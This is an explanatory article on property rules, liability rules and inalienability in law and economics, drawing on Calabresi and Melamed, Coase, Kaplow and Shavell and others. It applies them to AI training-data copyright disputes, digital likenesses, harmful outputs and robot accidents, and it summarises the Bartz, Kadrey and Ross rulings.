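# Property Rules and Liability Rules for Harms Caused by AI

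## What are property rules and liability rules?

Property rules and liability rules are two ways the law can protect a right. Under a property rule, others may take or use what the right covers only if the holder agrees to the price. Under a liability rule, they may do so without asking if they pay a price that a court, an agency or a statute sets. For example, a property rule protects a house against private buyers, so the owner can refuse any offer. A liability rule protects it against the government, which can take the house for a new road if it pays the assessed value.

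Scholars developed the distinction for land, pollution and traffic accidents, and it fits many current disputes about artificial intelligence. Companies train generative AI models, which produce new text, images or sound, on enormous collections of work by people who mostly never agreed to it. Other systems imitate an actor's voice, falsely state that a real person committed a crime, or steer a car into a pedestrian. In each case, the law has to settle whether the person harmed had the right to refuse beforehand or can only claim money afterwards.

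### Two separate questions

*Property Rules, Liability Rules, and Inalienability* (Calabresi and Melamed, 1972) distinguishes who holds an entitlement, meaning which of two conflicting parties the law favours, from how the law protects it. For example, one person may want to make noise while a neighbour wants silence. If the state favours neither, the stronger of them wins, so the state has to choose. It must then decide what the loser may do and whether the winner may sell the entitlement.

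The law makes a choice even when it leaves a loss with the victim. Calabresi and Melamed argued that when a driver injures someone and owes nothing, the state has given the driver an entitlement to be free of liability, and it will step in if the victim's friends try to collect by force. By the same reasoning, a legal system that leaves authors unpaid when a developer trains a model on their books has given the developer the same entitlement, even if no legislature voted on the matter.

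Calabresi and Melamed grouped the reasons for favouring one side under efficiency, the distribution of wealth, and other considerations of justice. An outcome is efficient in their sense if no change would benefit the winners enough for them to compensate the losers and still be better off. Efficiency suggests putting the cost of a harm on whoever can avoid it most cheaply. These reasons for favouring a side don't determine how the law should protect it. A society could decide that authors should win against AI developers and still disagree about whether to give them a veto or a payment.

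Under a property rule, the state decides who starts with the entitlement and leaves the price to the parties, so the holder's own valuation counts even if it is unusual. Under a liability rule, an official valuation replaces the holder's. Calabresi and Melamed imagined a landowner who says his land is worth $12,000 to him, although his neighbours sold identical tracts for $10,000. A court can't easily tell whether he is bluffing or loves the place, so it awards what the land is worth "objectively", and an owner who sincerely valued it more highly loses the difference.

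They added an inalienability rule, which forbids a transfer even between a willing seller and buyer. Krauss (1998), in *Encyclopedia of Law & Economics*, gives as examples the right to vote and kidneys in jurisdictions where people may donate one but not sell it. A statute could treat a person's face similarly by voiding any contract that signed away all future control over AI copies of it.

A single possession can fall under all three rules. A house is protected by a property rule against a private buyer and by a liability rule against the government, while an inalienability rule may void a sale the owner made when drunk. Similarly, whether authors have property-rule protection depends on how their work is being used. A novelist might be able to veto a film of the book but have no say over its use in AI training.

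### The four rules

The standard illustration is a factory whose smoke drifts over a neighbour's land. Legal writers had recognised three ways of resolving the dispute. Calabresi and Melamed saw that there was a fourth, because either party could hold the entitlement and either a property rule or a liability rule could protect it.

| Rule | Holder and protection | Factory and neighbour | Author and AI developer |
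|---|---|---|---|
| One | Neighbour or author; property rule | The neighbour can have the smoke stopped. The factory may continue only if it buys consent. | The author may forbid training. The developer needs a licence at a price the author accepts. |
| Two | Neighbour or author; liability rule | The factory may continue but must pay damages. | The developer may train but must pay a set price. |
| Three | Factory or developer; property rule | The factory may continue without paying. A neighbour who wants clean air must buy it at the factory's price. | The developer may train free. An author who wants a book left out must pay the developer to agree. |
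| Four | Factory or developer; liability rule | The neighbour may stop the smoke but must compensate the factory. | The author may stop the training but must compensate the developer. |

Courts have used rule two in well-known cases. In *Boomer v. Atlantic Cement* (1970), for example, a New York court let a cement company avoid an injunction (a court order to stop) if it paid its neighbours permanent damages.

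Rule four is stranger, and it may look perverse to authors because it would make a writer pay to keep a book out of someone else's product. Calabresi and Melamed defended it with the example of a factory that burns cheap coal, employs poor workers and pollutes a rich district. If the homeowners can compel the factory to burn cleaner coal but must cover the extra cost, the air improves and the workers keep their jobs. They added that the rule is more appealing where the factory was there before the houses. A comparable AI case would arise if a developer trained a model while the law allowed it and authors later won the power to have their books removed. Under rule four, the authors would have to pay for the retraining. Each author would then be tempted to wait for the others to pay, which is one reason courts seldom impose the rule.

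The usual court example of rule four is *Spur Industries v. Del E. Webb* (1972), in which an Arizona court closed a cattle feedlot and made the developer of the nearby housing pay the feedlot's moving costs. Fennell (2007) points out in *Property and Half-Torts* that the case fits the rule imperfectly. Rule four gives the complaining party an option to pay and stop the nuisance, whereas the Arizona court ordered both the closure and the payment.

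Fennell also reorganises the grid around two plainer questions, whether the activity is allowed and who bears the cost of that answer. Her version shows that under rule three a factory may emit smoke but has no right to have the smoke reach the neighbour's lungs, so the neighbour remains free to shut the windows or install an air purifier. Likewise, permission to train without payment would not by itself oblige an author to supply the text. The author could put it behind a paywall or block the software that gathers web pages, and either might cost far less than paying the developer not to train on it.

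### Why the choice would not matter if bargaining were free

The economic background to the grid is Coase's argument in *The Problem of Social Cost* (1960) that harm of this kind runs in both directions. A factory's smoke hurts the neighbour, but a ban on smoke hurts the factory. Coase's main example was a rancher whose cattle trample a farmer's crops. A third steer destroys an extra $3 of crops a year. If the rancher is liable, he pays the farmer $3 for keeping that steer. If he is not liable, the farmer will offer him up to $3 to get rid of it, and he gives up that $3 by keeping it. The steer costs him the same either way, so the size of the herd does not depend on whether he is liable.

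Economists later named the general claim the Coase theorem, which says that when rights are clear and bargaining costs nothing, the parties reach an efficient result no matter who holds the right at the start. To apply it to each of the four rules, suppose that using a book in training is worth $50 to a developer and costs the book's author $30 in lost sales.

- Under rule one, the developer buys permission for something between $30 and $50.
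- Under rule two, it pays the $30 that a court sets.
- Under rule three, the author would pay at most $30 to prevent the training, too little to tempt the developer.
- Under rule four, the author would have to pay $50 to stop it, and does not.

The developer trains on the book in every case. If the author's loss were $80, the book would stay out in every case, because the author would refuse any price the developer could offer, or would pay the developer to stop. The rules still affect who ends up richer, which is why authors and AI companies fight over them. Calabresi and Melamed also noted that wealth affects what people can offer for a right, so even free bargaining may produce different amounts of noise or smoke under different rules.

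To bargain, people have to find one another, negotiate, draw up a contract and check that the other side keeps to it. Coase called these operations "often extremely costly", and economists call the costs transaction costs. Without bargaining, rule one keeps out the book that was worth using, and rule three lets in the book whose use does $80 of harm for $50 of benefit. Rules two and four can still give the right answer, but only if the court's figures are accurate.

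Even two neighbours with lawyers may not bargain. Fennell cites a study by the legal scholar Ward Farnsworth of twenty nuisance cases, and the parties did not strike a deal after judgment in any of them. The sample is small, and some of the judgments may already have been efficient, but the result gives little support to the idea that parties routinely correct a court's mistake by making a deal.

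Bargaining is harder when more people must agree. Calabresi and Melamed described a tract of land with 1,000 owners, each of whom values a parcel at $8,000, and a town whose residents would together pay $10 million to turn the tract into a park. The sale would create $2 million of value. But enough owners may hold out for a bigger share of that $2 million to push the total price above $10 million, and the sale would then fail. A liability rule, here the government's power to take land at an assessed price, stops owners from holding out.

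Training data has many more owners than the land for the park. Gans (2024), in *Copyright Policy Options for Generative Artificial Intelligence*, assumes in an economic model that the volume of material makes licence negotiations between copyright holders and AI providers impossible. Unlike the park's landowners, an individual author has little power to hold out, because the town needs every parcel but an AI developer can usually drop one novel and train on the rest. The greater obstacle is the number of separate deals, which collective licensing could reduce. Economists have since disagreed about how far transaction costs justify a liability rule.

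### Which remedies belong to which rule

A right's practical value depends on how courts respond when someone violates it, so the surest way to identify a rule is to look at the remedy. In Krauss's example, if Jill learns that Jack plans to take her car, she can get a court order forbidding it. If he takes it anyway, she can get the car back and the state can punish him. If he has destroyed it, she gets money, typically including a punitive amount. All of these remedies protect her veto over the taking of her car. If Jack instead dents the car by accident, he owes compensation at market prices, and nobody could have forbidden him to drive.

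Criminal penalties, like injunctions, enforce property rules. Calabresi and Melamed explained why by answering a student who asked why a thief shouldn't just be charged the value of what he stole. That would turn every property rule into a liability rule, since anyone willing to pay the official price could take the item without the owner's consent. The penalty therefore has to exceed the owner's loss by what they called an "undefinable kicker," large enough that a would-be thief would offer to buy the item instead.

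Liability rules include compensatory damages, which aim to match the loss, and statutory licences, which permit a use in return for a fee set by law or by a public body. *Property Rules and Liability Rules, Once Again* (Hylton, 2005) describes property rules as prohibiting conduct and liability rules as pricing it.

Statutory damages, which a court awards within a range set by law and without proof of actual loss, can work as either a liability rule or a property rule. If a licence for a book costs $500 and the court awards $500, a developer can treat the award as a late licence fee. An award of $50,000 per book would make asking first the only sensible choice. The effect also depends on the chance of being caught. If only one infringer in ten pays, damages of ten times the loss only make the average payment equal to the average harm.

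Gordon-Tapiero and Kaplan (2025), in *Generative AI Training as Unjust Enrichment*, apply this distinction to the American copyright dispute over AI training. If training infringes copyright, authors get injunctions and statutory damages, which amount to property-rule protection. If training is fair use, which permits some uses without consent or payment, authors get nothing. Gordon-Tapiero and Kaplan want courts to take a middle course by using the law of unjust enrichment. Developers would pay roughly the market value of the works they used, and authors could not stop them from using those works. They warn that the property rule could end generative AI altogether. That forecast depends on licensing being unworkable, because an injunction shuts down an activity only when the parties don't reach a deal.

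### A liability rule is not the same as liability law

The term "liability rule" has a different meaning from "liability law", which in everyday usage is the body of law that makes people answer for harm they cause. Much of that law belongs to tort, the law of civil wrongs. Liability law can enforce a property rule, as when a neighbour sues a factory in tort and wins an injunction. A liability rule can apply even where no one has committed a wrong, as when a government takes land for a park and pays for it. Similarly, a company "liable" for copyright infringement may be ordered to stop, which enforces a property rule, while a company that pays a statutory licence fee acts under a liability rule and has infringed nothing.

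Accident law consists mostly of liability rules, in two main forms. Under strict liability, whoever causes a harm pays for it, careful or not. This is rule two, under which the victim is entitled to be free from injury, but the injurer may continue the activity and pay. Under negligence, the injurer pays only for harm that results from a failure to take reasonable care. Hylton counts negligence as a type of liability rule, but it does not fit entirely under one of the numbered rules. Fennell treats the standard of care as determining which rule applies. She suggests that the law might leave the cost of an accident on the victim when the driver was attentive and shift it to the driver who was using a phone. On that view, careless driving falls under rule two and careful driving under rule three.

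If a delivery robot knocks someone over even though its maker tested it as thoroughly as anyone could reasonably ask, strict liability makes the maker pay, while negligence leaves the cost with the injured person. These two forms of liability give makers different reasons to take care and to limit how many robots they send out, but neither lets a pedestrian keep the robots off the pavement in advance.

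### Where the AI conflicts fall

According to Calabresi and Melamed, the law treats thieves and drivers differently because a thief knows whom he will rob and could have offered to buy what he took, while a driver doesn't know whom he might hit and can't negotiate with everyone on the road. *Property Rules Versus Liability Rules* (Kaplow and Shavell, 1996) also tries to explain why the law generally protects possessions with property rules but often uses liability rules for pollution and car accidents.

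The same test separates the main AI conflicts. A company that makes a digital replica (a realistic computer-made imitation of an identifiable person's face or voice) usually knows whom it is copying and can ask for permission. A developer (the firm that builds a model) could in principle list the works it trains on, but there may be millions of them. The creators of those works can lose income even if the model never reproduces any of their work. Pasquale, Malone and Ting (2025), in *Copyright, Learnright, and Fair Use*, warn that artists with a distinctive style may struggle to sell new work against very cheap AI substitutes. Neither the developer nor the deployer (the firm that puts the model to use) can usually tell in advance who the victim of a harmful output or an accident will be.

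| Conflict | Typical victim | Typical harm | Could the parties bargain beforehand? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | Author, artist or news publisher | Unpaid use of the work; sales lost to AI substitutes | Yes with large owners, rarely with every creator |
| Likeness | Performer or private person | Loss of control over face or voice; lost fees; humiliation | Usually, since the maker knows whom it is copying |
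| Outputs | Person whom a false statement names, or owner of a work that the output copies | Damaged reputation; lost sales | Rarely before the output appears |
| Accidents | Road user, patient or other bystander | Injury, death or damaged property | Almost never with strangers, sometimes with customers |

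## When does economic theory favour each rule?

The standard advice in law and economics is to use a property rule where bargaining costs are low and a liability rule where they are high. Calabresi and Melamed gave similar advice in 1972, with qualifications that later writers mostly dropped. In *Property Rules and Liability Rules*, Krier and Schwab (1995) complained that the advice had become "virtual dogma" and that it was wrong. The advice works in simple cases, and a short numerical example shows where it fails.

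### The standard advice in numbers

Let B be the user's gain from some use, H the holder's loss, D the damages a court would award and t the cost of bargaining. The use is worthwhile when B is greater than H. If a property rule protects the holder, the use goes ahead only when B − H is greater than t, because the gain from a deal must cover t. If a liability rule protects the holder and nobody bargains, the use goes ahead whenever B is greater than D, so H affects the decision only through the court's estimate of it.

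Suppose a developer would gain $130 by training on a book, and the author would lose $100. Finding the author and agreeing on terms would cost $50. Under a property rule, the developer needs the author's permission, but a deal would cost more to make than the $30 of value it would create, so the rule blocks a worthwhile use. Under a liability rule, if a court would award exactly $100, the developer trains on the book, pays the author and comes out $30 ahead, and the author is no worse off.

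Now suppose the developer would gain only $80. The author would still lose $100, but the court puts the loss at $60, perhaps because it looks at past licence fees and misses the lost sales. The developer trains on the book, pays $60 in damages and keeps $20. The author is left $40 worse off, so together they are $20 worse off than if the book had not been used. A property rule would have prevented this, because the developer would not have paid the $100 the author would want for a gain of only $80.

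| Case | B | H | D | t | Property rule | Liability rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Costly bargaining, accurate damages | $130 | $100 | $100 | $50 | No use; $30 forgone | Use; gain of $30 before court costs |
| Cheap bargaining, accurate damages | $130 | $100 | $100 | $5 | Use by agreement; gain of $25 | Use; gain of $30 before court costs |
| Damages too low | $80 | $100 | $60 | $50 | No use; nothing lost | Use; loss of $20 |
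| Damages too high | $130 | $100 | $150 | $50 | No use; $30 forgone | No use; $30 forgone |

Economists usually prefer property rules when bargaining is cheap, as in the example where negotiation costs $5. Both rules allow the use there, but the negotiation almost certainly costs less than a hearing about the author's losses. When damages are too high, the liability rule works like a property rule.

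A wrong award doesn't always produce a wrong decision. If B is $130 and H is $100, any award D below $130 lets the book in, as it should, and the court's mistake changes only who gets the money. The decision is wrong only when B falls between D and H, and the waste is then smaller than the court's error.

Bargaining costs rise with the number of owners. Suppose that 1,000 authors would each lose $1 and a developer would gain $1,500 from using all their work, for a net gain of $500. If each deal costs $1 to make, the developer would spend $1,000 on bargaining and at least another $1,000 on paying the authors. That is more than the $1,500 it would gain, so it would not make the deals even if no author held out for a higher price. Under a liability rule, the developer would instead pay $1,000 into a fund to compensate the authors. This would preserve some of the $500 if finding and paying them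 costs the fund less than 50 cents per author. Private licensing bodies like those studied by the legal scholar Robert Merges may also cut the cost per author by selling permission for many works at once.

The problem is worse if the owners have to agree among themselves. Krier and Schwab quote a formula from the judge and scholar Richard Posner for the number of links between n people, n(n − 1)/2, which gives 499,500 links for 1,000 authors.

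Even two parties can fail to reach a deal that would benefit both. Shavell (2003), in *Economic Analysis of Property Law*, gives the example of a factory that could prevent $50 of harm to its neighbour by installing a $30 smoke filter. The neighbour has to pay for the filter but doesn't know its price, and thinks there is an 80% chance that it costs $20 and a 20% chance that it costs $30. The factory would certainly accept just over $30. But offering just over $20 has a lower expected cost for the neighbour, about $26, which includes the 20% chance that the factory refuses and the neighbour suffers $50 of harm. The neighbour therefore makes the lower offer, the factory refuses because the filter actually costs $30, and the smoke continues. A news publisher and an AI developer can misjudge each other in the same way, even with lawyers on both sides.

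### Why average damages may be good enough

Courts seldom know exactly how much a particular person has lost, but they can set damages at the average harm for similar cases. Kaplow and Shavell argued in 1996 that when bargaining fails, such damages can do better than a property rule for some important externalities, meaning harms that an activity imposes on outsiders.

The argument for liability rules depends on the injurer knowing more than the court about the cost of preventing harm. In Shavell's illustration, pollution does $100 of harm and a filter costs either $75 or $150, but only the factory knows which. A court that must either ban the smoke or allow it will sometimes choose wrongly. If the court instead makes the factory pay $100 for polluting, the factory will buy the filter if it costs $75 and pay the $100 if the filter costs $150, which is the right choice in each case. The court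 needs to estimate the harm but not the cost of the filter.

The harm may be uncertain too. Kaplow and Shavell supposed that it was equally likely to be $500, $1,000 or $1,500, so average damages would be $1,000. We can add two equally common types of user, one gaining $1,300 from the activity and the other $700, and assume that nobody can bargain.

- If the holder has a veto, neither type acts, and society gains nothing.
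- If users may act without paying, both types do. One adds $300 on average and the other destroys $300, so society again gains nothing.
- If users must pay $1,000, only the type with $1,300 to gain acts. Society gains $300 on average each time, or $150 per user across both types.

The liability rule still allows some inefficient harms. When a user who gains $1,300 harms someone who loses $1,500, the net loss is $200. But that user is just as likely to harm someone who loses $500, for a net gain of $800, or someone who loses $1,000, for a net gain of $300. Any award between $700 and $1,300 would separate the two types of user equally well.

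This works only if the court's estimate of average harm is roughly right and users' gains don't rise with holders' losses. If the users who gain $1,300 mostly caused harms of $1,500, they would pay their $1,000 and go ahead, causing a net loss of $200 nearly every time. The connection between gains and losses is usually weak for smoke, because what a factory saves by burning dirty coal has little to do with whether the neighbour has asthma. It could be stronger for training data, because the expert writing that most improves a model may also be the writing whose sales the model can most easily replace.

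### Why the argument is weaker for things people own

Kaplow and Shavell preferred liability rules, but they saw a strong theoretical case for protecting ordinary possessions with property rules. Smith (2004) acknowledges this exception in *Property and Property Rules* while criticising the rest of their argument.

Suppose a liability rule let anyone take a bicycle by paying $500, the average value of bicycles. Takers would leave the $200 bicycles and choose the $800 ones, because a good bicycle is worth more to almost everybody. Each owner who lost an $800 bicycle would be $300 short, and moving a bicycle between two people who value it equally creates no gain to offset the trouble. The owner could pay one taker to go away, but others could still take the bicycle, whereas a homeowner who pays the factory next door to stop its smoke has dealt with the problem.

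People also have less reason to make things that others can take. In Shavell's example, someone who works for two hours produces goods worth 18 to them, and the effort counts as a loss of 13. If others can take half the goods without paying, the worker keeps goods worth only 10. Working one hour would leave them with goods worth 5, for a loss of 6 in effort, so they stop working. Full compensation would remove the problem, but damages that are regularly too low would bring part of it back.

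Some economists reject even this argument for property rules. In *A Critique of 'Tangibility' as the Basis for Property Rules*, Ayres and Goldbart objected that Kaplow and Shavell had compared good property rules with liability rules that set damages badly and left the decision to the wrong party. They argued that better-chosen liability rules outperform property rules in every one of Kaplow and Shavell's examples.

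*Exchange Efficiency* (2024) finds that, under fairly mild assumptions, exchange can be efficient without strong ownership rights, even if damages are far below what the owner loses. Its model allows people to threaten to take an asset and owners to pay them not to. When B is $80, H is $100 and D is $60, the author could pay the developer between $20 and $40 not to use the book, if bargaining were cheap enough. But the model concerns the exchange of goods, and an author who expects to keep paying developers not to use their work has less reason to write another book.

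A book used for training partly resembles both the smoky air and the bicycle. The author still has the book after a developer copies it, so the loss is less direct than in a theft. But any number of developers can copy the same book, and paying one to abstain would not stop the others.

### Can a liability rule make people bargain honestly?

In *Solomonic Bargaining* (1995), Ayres and Talley argued that a liability rule, which the standard advice treats as a substitute for bargaining, could also make bargaining easier when each party knows something the other doesn't. A seller normally exaggerates what a right is worth and a buyer understates it, so they may miss a deal that would have suited both.

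Ayres and Talley imagined two people with competing claims to a site where either could build a shopping mall. If one offers a very low price for the other's claim, the other can reply, "If that's all it's worth, I'll buy yours." Someone who might end up as either buyer or seller has less to gain from overstating or understating a claim's value. They called this an "identity crisis." A liability rule produces the same effect because it divides control, giving one party the right and the other an option to take it at a fixed price.

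Suppose a liability rule lets a developer train on a book for a fixed price of $100. An author who would lose only $60 would welcome that payment. If the developer values the book at $80 and so won't pay $100, this author will offer to license it for less, say $70. An author who would lose $150 would rather keep the book out. If the developer would gain $120 and therefore intends to train, this author will offer to pay perhaps $30 to prevent it. The first author has no reason to pay to prevent training that would bring in $100, and the second won't license the book for less than $100, so the developer learns from either offer whether the author's loss is above or below $100. Under a property rule, both authors would ask for a high price, and the developer would learn less about their losses.

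This theory implies that damages should not track each holder's actual loss if the parties can bargain. When a court will measure the loss later, the holder often has a better idea of the eventual award than the user does, which gives the parties one more thing to bluff about. Ayres and Talley discuss compulsory licences for intellectual property as an application, and a flat fee for each book would be an award of this type. They claimed only that some liability rule would beat the best property rule, not that one chosen at random would, so somebody still has to find the right fee. The parties also reveal their information through offers, so the effect is of little use where a developer can't afford to contact the authors.

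Kaplow and Shavell (1995), in *Do Liability Rules Facilitate Bargaining?*, replied that making parties reveal information has an uncertain effect on bargaining. They preferred a simpler argument for liability rules, that negotiations sometimes fail and the parties then end up better off under a liability rule. In a rejoinder, Ayres and Talley contrasted this with Posner's view that property rules do better until bargaining becomes difficult enough. They said that Kaplow and Shavell judged cases of intermediate bargaining difficulty by looking at the two extremes, whereas a liability rule might also improve the bargaining in those intermediate cases.

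Both pairs of scholars therefore favoured liability rules when bargaining works imperfectly, but for different reasons, which affect how a legislature should set a fee. If the fee matters mainly when talks fail, it should match average losses as closely as possible. If it also encourages deals, a simple and predictable figure has some value even when it is slightly inaccurate.

### What it costs to put a price on a loss

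Krier and Schwab made the more basic objection that people who recommend liability rules when bargaining is difficult usually assume a court can work out the damages cheaply and correctly. They credited the economist A. Mitchell Polinsky with exposing this mistake and illustrated it with a factory that could stop polluting for $100,000. The pollution does $120,000 of harm, but the judge estimates $90,000, so the factory pays that amount and keeps polluting, even though stopping would cost less than the harm.

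Krier and Schwab sorted disputes by whether the parties can bargain and whether the court can measure the loss. If the parties can bargain, either rule will do, since they can correct the court's mistakes. If they can't bargain but the court can measure the loss, a liability rule is better. If they can't bargain and the court can't measure the loss, neither rule works well, and Krier and Schwab called this case "hopeless."

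They also thought that bargaining and valuation would often both be hard, because what makes bargaining hard tends to make valuation hard. For example, a thousand neighbours are hard to negotiate with, and their losses are hard to add up. Two neighbours who can hide their true valuations from each other can also hide them from a judge.

Courts usually award market value even when the owner valued the property more highly, as with the $10,000 tract that its owner valued at $12,000. Krier and Schwab pointed out that the errors in these awards are mostly too low, because owners who value a property at less than the market price will generally have sold it before the dispute begins. In a 1927 pollution case, Judge Learned Hand refused to accept an owner's valuation of a summer house because people spend money on country houses to suit their fancy. Krier and Schwab objected, half-jokingly, that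 if judges may pretend the market price is the loss, they could just as well pretend that the parties are able to bargain, which would make property rules look perfect.

They were equally sceptical about average damages. They asked how a judge would discover that the possible losses were $500, $1,000 and $1,500, let alone that they were equally likely. Kaplow and Shavell suggested that experts could draw up tables of standard sums for losses that courts now leave out. That seems reasonable for broken legs, because courts and insurers see many of them. A standard sum is much harder to set for a novelist whose readers turn to machine-written fiction, because nobody knows how many would have bought the next book.

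How much of Kaplow and Shavell's result holds depends on the size of the bias. In the example with two types of user, damages of $800 would work as well as the correct $1,000. Damages of $600 would let both types act, so the liability rule would achieve no more than letting everyone use the right free. Krier and Schwab concluded that when courts and bargaining both work badly, there is no general reason to prefer either rule. That conclusion is slightly too strong where courts have at least a rough idea of the harm, because even an imprecise award can stop the users who have least to gain, while a property rule leaves the right wherever the law first put it.

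### What a simple right to refuse saves

Legal systems protect a great deal with property rules, which would be odd if liability rules were as good as many economists thought. Smith argues that they do so because property rules reduce the information people need. A stranger who comes to a fence needs to know only that the land belongs to someone else, not who owns it, what the owner plans to do there or how much harm a short cut across the field would do. The owner can choose among many uses without reporting any of them to an official. Under a liability rule, somebody has to identify the uses that matter and put a value on each.

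Smith cites a Wisconsin case, *Jacque v. Steenberg Homes* (1997), in which a company moved a mobile home across private land after the owners had refused all its offers. The company did almost no damage, and the jury awarded only nominal compensation, but the state's highest court upheld $100,000 in punitive damages. If the company had owed only compensation for the actual damage, it would have had no reason to ask the owners' permission.

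Awarding average damages also causes a problem that Smith thinks economists tend to assume away. He describes assets that each have a 75% chance of being worth $100 and a 25% chance of being worth $40, for an expected value of $85. If a court awards $85 every time and takers can't tell the assets apart, the court's errors cancel out. But a taker who can tell will take only the $100 assets and underpay by $15 on each. AI developers may well be able to tell, because they can test how much a body of text improves a model, and neither the author nor a judge can easily check the result.

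In other cases nobody knows the possible values or their probabilities, so a court can't calculate an average. Smith borrows the economist Frank Knight's distinction between risk, which people can express as odds, and uncertainty, which they can't. A court that tried in 2010 to price every future use of a photographer's online pictures would probably not have thought of training an image generator. Under a property rule, the owner keeps the value of unforeseen uses without anyone having to predict them, provided the right covers those uses when they arise.

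Smith adds that owners who can rely on the law spend less on protecting themselves. An author's paywall against AI training, for instance, also keeps out readers.

Contrary to Smith's premise that property rules dominate, *Who Owns What?* contends that liability rules protect most productive property. *Optional Law in Property* reports that some property scholars, by contrast, would keep property rules as the default for property, and object that much of the writing in favour of liability rules relies on examples from outside property law. The disagreement matters for AI because it isn't obvious whether training on a book is more like walking onto someone's land or letting smoke drift over it.

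### When nobody can see the boundary

A right is easier to respect when people can tell what it covers. Lemley and Weiser (2007), in *Should Property or Liability Rules Govern Information?*, argued that the classic case for injunctions depends on being able to define and enforce rights effectively, and that many technology markets fail this test. If a court can't limit an injunction to the protected right, the injunction also stops conduct that the right does not cover.

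Suppose a developer trains a model on a million books and later learns that it needed permission for one of them. If engineers can't reliably remove one book from a finished model, an order to stop using that book is in effect an order to stop using the model. If retraining would cost $5 million, the author could demand nearly that much for a licence that might have cost $500 before training, when the developer could simply have left the book out. Once the model is trained, a right to refuse can therefore give the author control over far more than the book.

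This is less of a problem where a company can separate the protected thing from everything else. An order to stop selling copies of one singer's voice need not affect the company's other voices. The text of a novel also has fairly clear limits, but its style does not, so a property rule over style would leave writers and developers unsure what they needed permission to do.

Smith (2007), in *Intellectual Property as Property*, concedes that exclusive rights have greater drawbacks for information than for land. Two farmers can't plough the same field for different crops, but any number of people can use the same text, so a veto over the text blocks uses that would have taken nothing from anyone else. Smith still sees a possible advantage in exclusion because it is cheaper than specifying and pricing each use separately. This saving has to be weighed against the worthwhile uses that the veto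 prevents, which will be more numerous where licences are expensive to arrange.

### Five questions to ask about each conflict

The choice between the rules depends on facts that differ from one AI conflict to the next.

| Question | Favours a property rule | Favours a liability rule |
|---|---|---|
| How many parties have to agree? | A few, who can find one another | Many, each with a small stake |
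| Who knows the value? | Only the holder knows the loss | The user knows the gain, and a court can estimate the loss |
| How accurate are damages? | Usually too low, or takers can pick out whatever the court undervalues | About right on average |
| Can the user pay? | The harm could exceed the user's assets and insurance | The user can pay in full |
| Can anyone reverse the harm? | No, and money is a poor substitute | Yes, or money makes up for it |

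Ability to pay matters because a firm with $1 million has no more to lose from causing $100 million of harm than from causing $1 million. Shavell therefore finds liability rules less suitable for very large harms.

A mistake costs more when it can't be reversed. In the earlier case, the developer gains $80, the author loses $100 and the court awards $60. If these are yearly amounts, and the court notices its error after two years and can end the use, the mistake has wasted $40. If nobody can end the use, because the developer has published the model and thousands of people have copied it, the waste continues at $20 a year. A right to refuse helps in that situation only if the holder can exercise it before the release.

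The factors that favour each rule can conflict. Training data involves a great many parties, which favours a liability rule, but authors' losses are hard to measure, which weakens the case for one. Deaths in road accidents are irreversible, which favours requiring consent, but a driverless-car company cannot ask every pedestrian for permission. Where private consent is impossible and payment comes too late, a public body can set safety requirements in advance. Shavell treats this approach as a separate tool from both property rights and liability.

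## Does current copyright law let creators refuse AI training?

In the United States, whether creators can refuse AI training depends on fair use. Copying a whole book without permission normally infringes copyright, so a property rule protects authors against training unless the training is fair use. If it is, they cannot refuse or demand payment. Congress has created statutory licences that let people use music in some ways without permission if they pay, but none for AI training.

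Judges decide fair use by weighing four factors: the purpose of the use, the nature of the work, the amount taken and the effect on the work's market. Under the first factor, they ask whether the use is transformative, meaning that it has a new purpose or character. They apply the factors to the facts of each case, so the outcome can differ from one developer to another.

### Bought books and pirated books

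In *Bartz v. Anthropic* (2025), the result depended on where the copies came from. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, downloaded more than seven million pirated copies of books. It later spent millions of dollars on printed books, many second-hand, then cut off the bindings and scanned the pages. Three authors sued. In June 2025 Judge William Alsup, of the federal court in northern California, considered each kind of copying separately.

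He held that the training was fair use. He considered it highly transformative, and the authors did not allege that Claude had given users copies of their books. He also found that scanning the purchased books was fair use, because each scan replaced a paper copy that Anthropic then destroyed. But he held that fair use did not cover the pirated collection. Anthropic had meant to keep those files as a permanent library, including books it might never train on, and it could have bought the books instead.

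The ruling therefore let authors stop developers from pirating their books, but not from training on purchased copies. A developer could buy a used novel for $5 and train on it, and the author would earn nothing from the sale.

### A ruling about missing evidence

Two days later Judge Vince Chhabria, of the same court, ruled for Meta in *Kadrey v. Meta* (2025). Thirteen authors had sued over Meta's use of pirated books to train its Llama models. Chhabria treated the downloads as a step towards training, so the training's transformative purpose also counted in favour of the downloads. The piracy therefore mattered less to him than it had to Alsup.

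Chhabria cared more about the effect on the market. A model trained on novels can produce vast numbers of competing novels, and he expected this "market dilution" to often defeat a fair use defence. Alsup had dismissed a similar complaint, comparing it to an objection to teaching schoolchildren to write well. But the thirteen authors in Chhabria's case hardly raised dilution and offered no useful evidence of it. They argued instead that they had lost licence fees and that Llama could reproduce their text, although tests extracted no more than 50 words from any of their books.

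Judge Chhabria wrote that Meta won because "these plaintiffs made the wrong arguments." He said his decision did not establish that Meta's training was lawful. The decision also binds only the thirteen authors who sued, because the case was not a class action. Another novelist could bring the same claim with sales data and might win.

Chhabria also rejected the warning that requiring permission would halt AI development. He reasoned that if books are as valuable for training as developers say, developers will find a way to pay for them. Gordon-Tapiero and Kaplan were more pessimistic, and Meta's experience gives them some support. The company had discussed spending up to $100 million on licences, but it found that publishers often did not hold the training rights. Those rights belonged to individual authors, who were too scattered for Meta to make the deals easily.

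### The search engine that copied Westlaw

The first ruling on AI training from a US appeals court came in a dispute between two companies that could easily contact each other. Thomson Reuters owns Westlaw, a legal database whose editors write headnotes, short summaries of the points of law in a court opinion. Ross Intelligence, a start-up, wanted to train a rival search engine. Skadden's *Court Reverses Itself in AI Training Data Case* (2025) reports that Ross asked for a licence and Thomson Reuters refused. Ross then bought training material that another company had derived from the headnotes.

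On 29 September 2026 the Court of Appeals for the Third Circuit ruled against Ross in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. ROSS Intelligence Inc* (Montgomery-Reeves, 2026). The court's opinion describes how the copying worked. A contractor wrote about 25,000 memos, each with a legal question and four to six passages from court opinions, graded from great to irrelevant. The writers used thousands of headnotes to frame the questions, and the passages they graded "great" were most often the ones Westlaw had linked to the headnote. Ross's program learned from the memos which passages answer which questions.

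The court held that 2,243 of the headnotes were original enough for copyright and that Ross's use of them was not fair use. Ross pointed out that its customers never saw a headnote. According to *Fair Use Looks Past the Model* (Brinsa, 2026), the court accepted that training was arguably a slightly different use, but looked at what the training was for. Westlaw and Ross both used headnotes to help people find law. The court also held that "ease is not a justification for copying." Ross had used the headnotes because that was easier, and the court noted that Ross could have written its questions from some ten million free court opinions.

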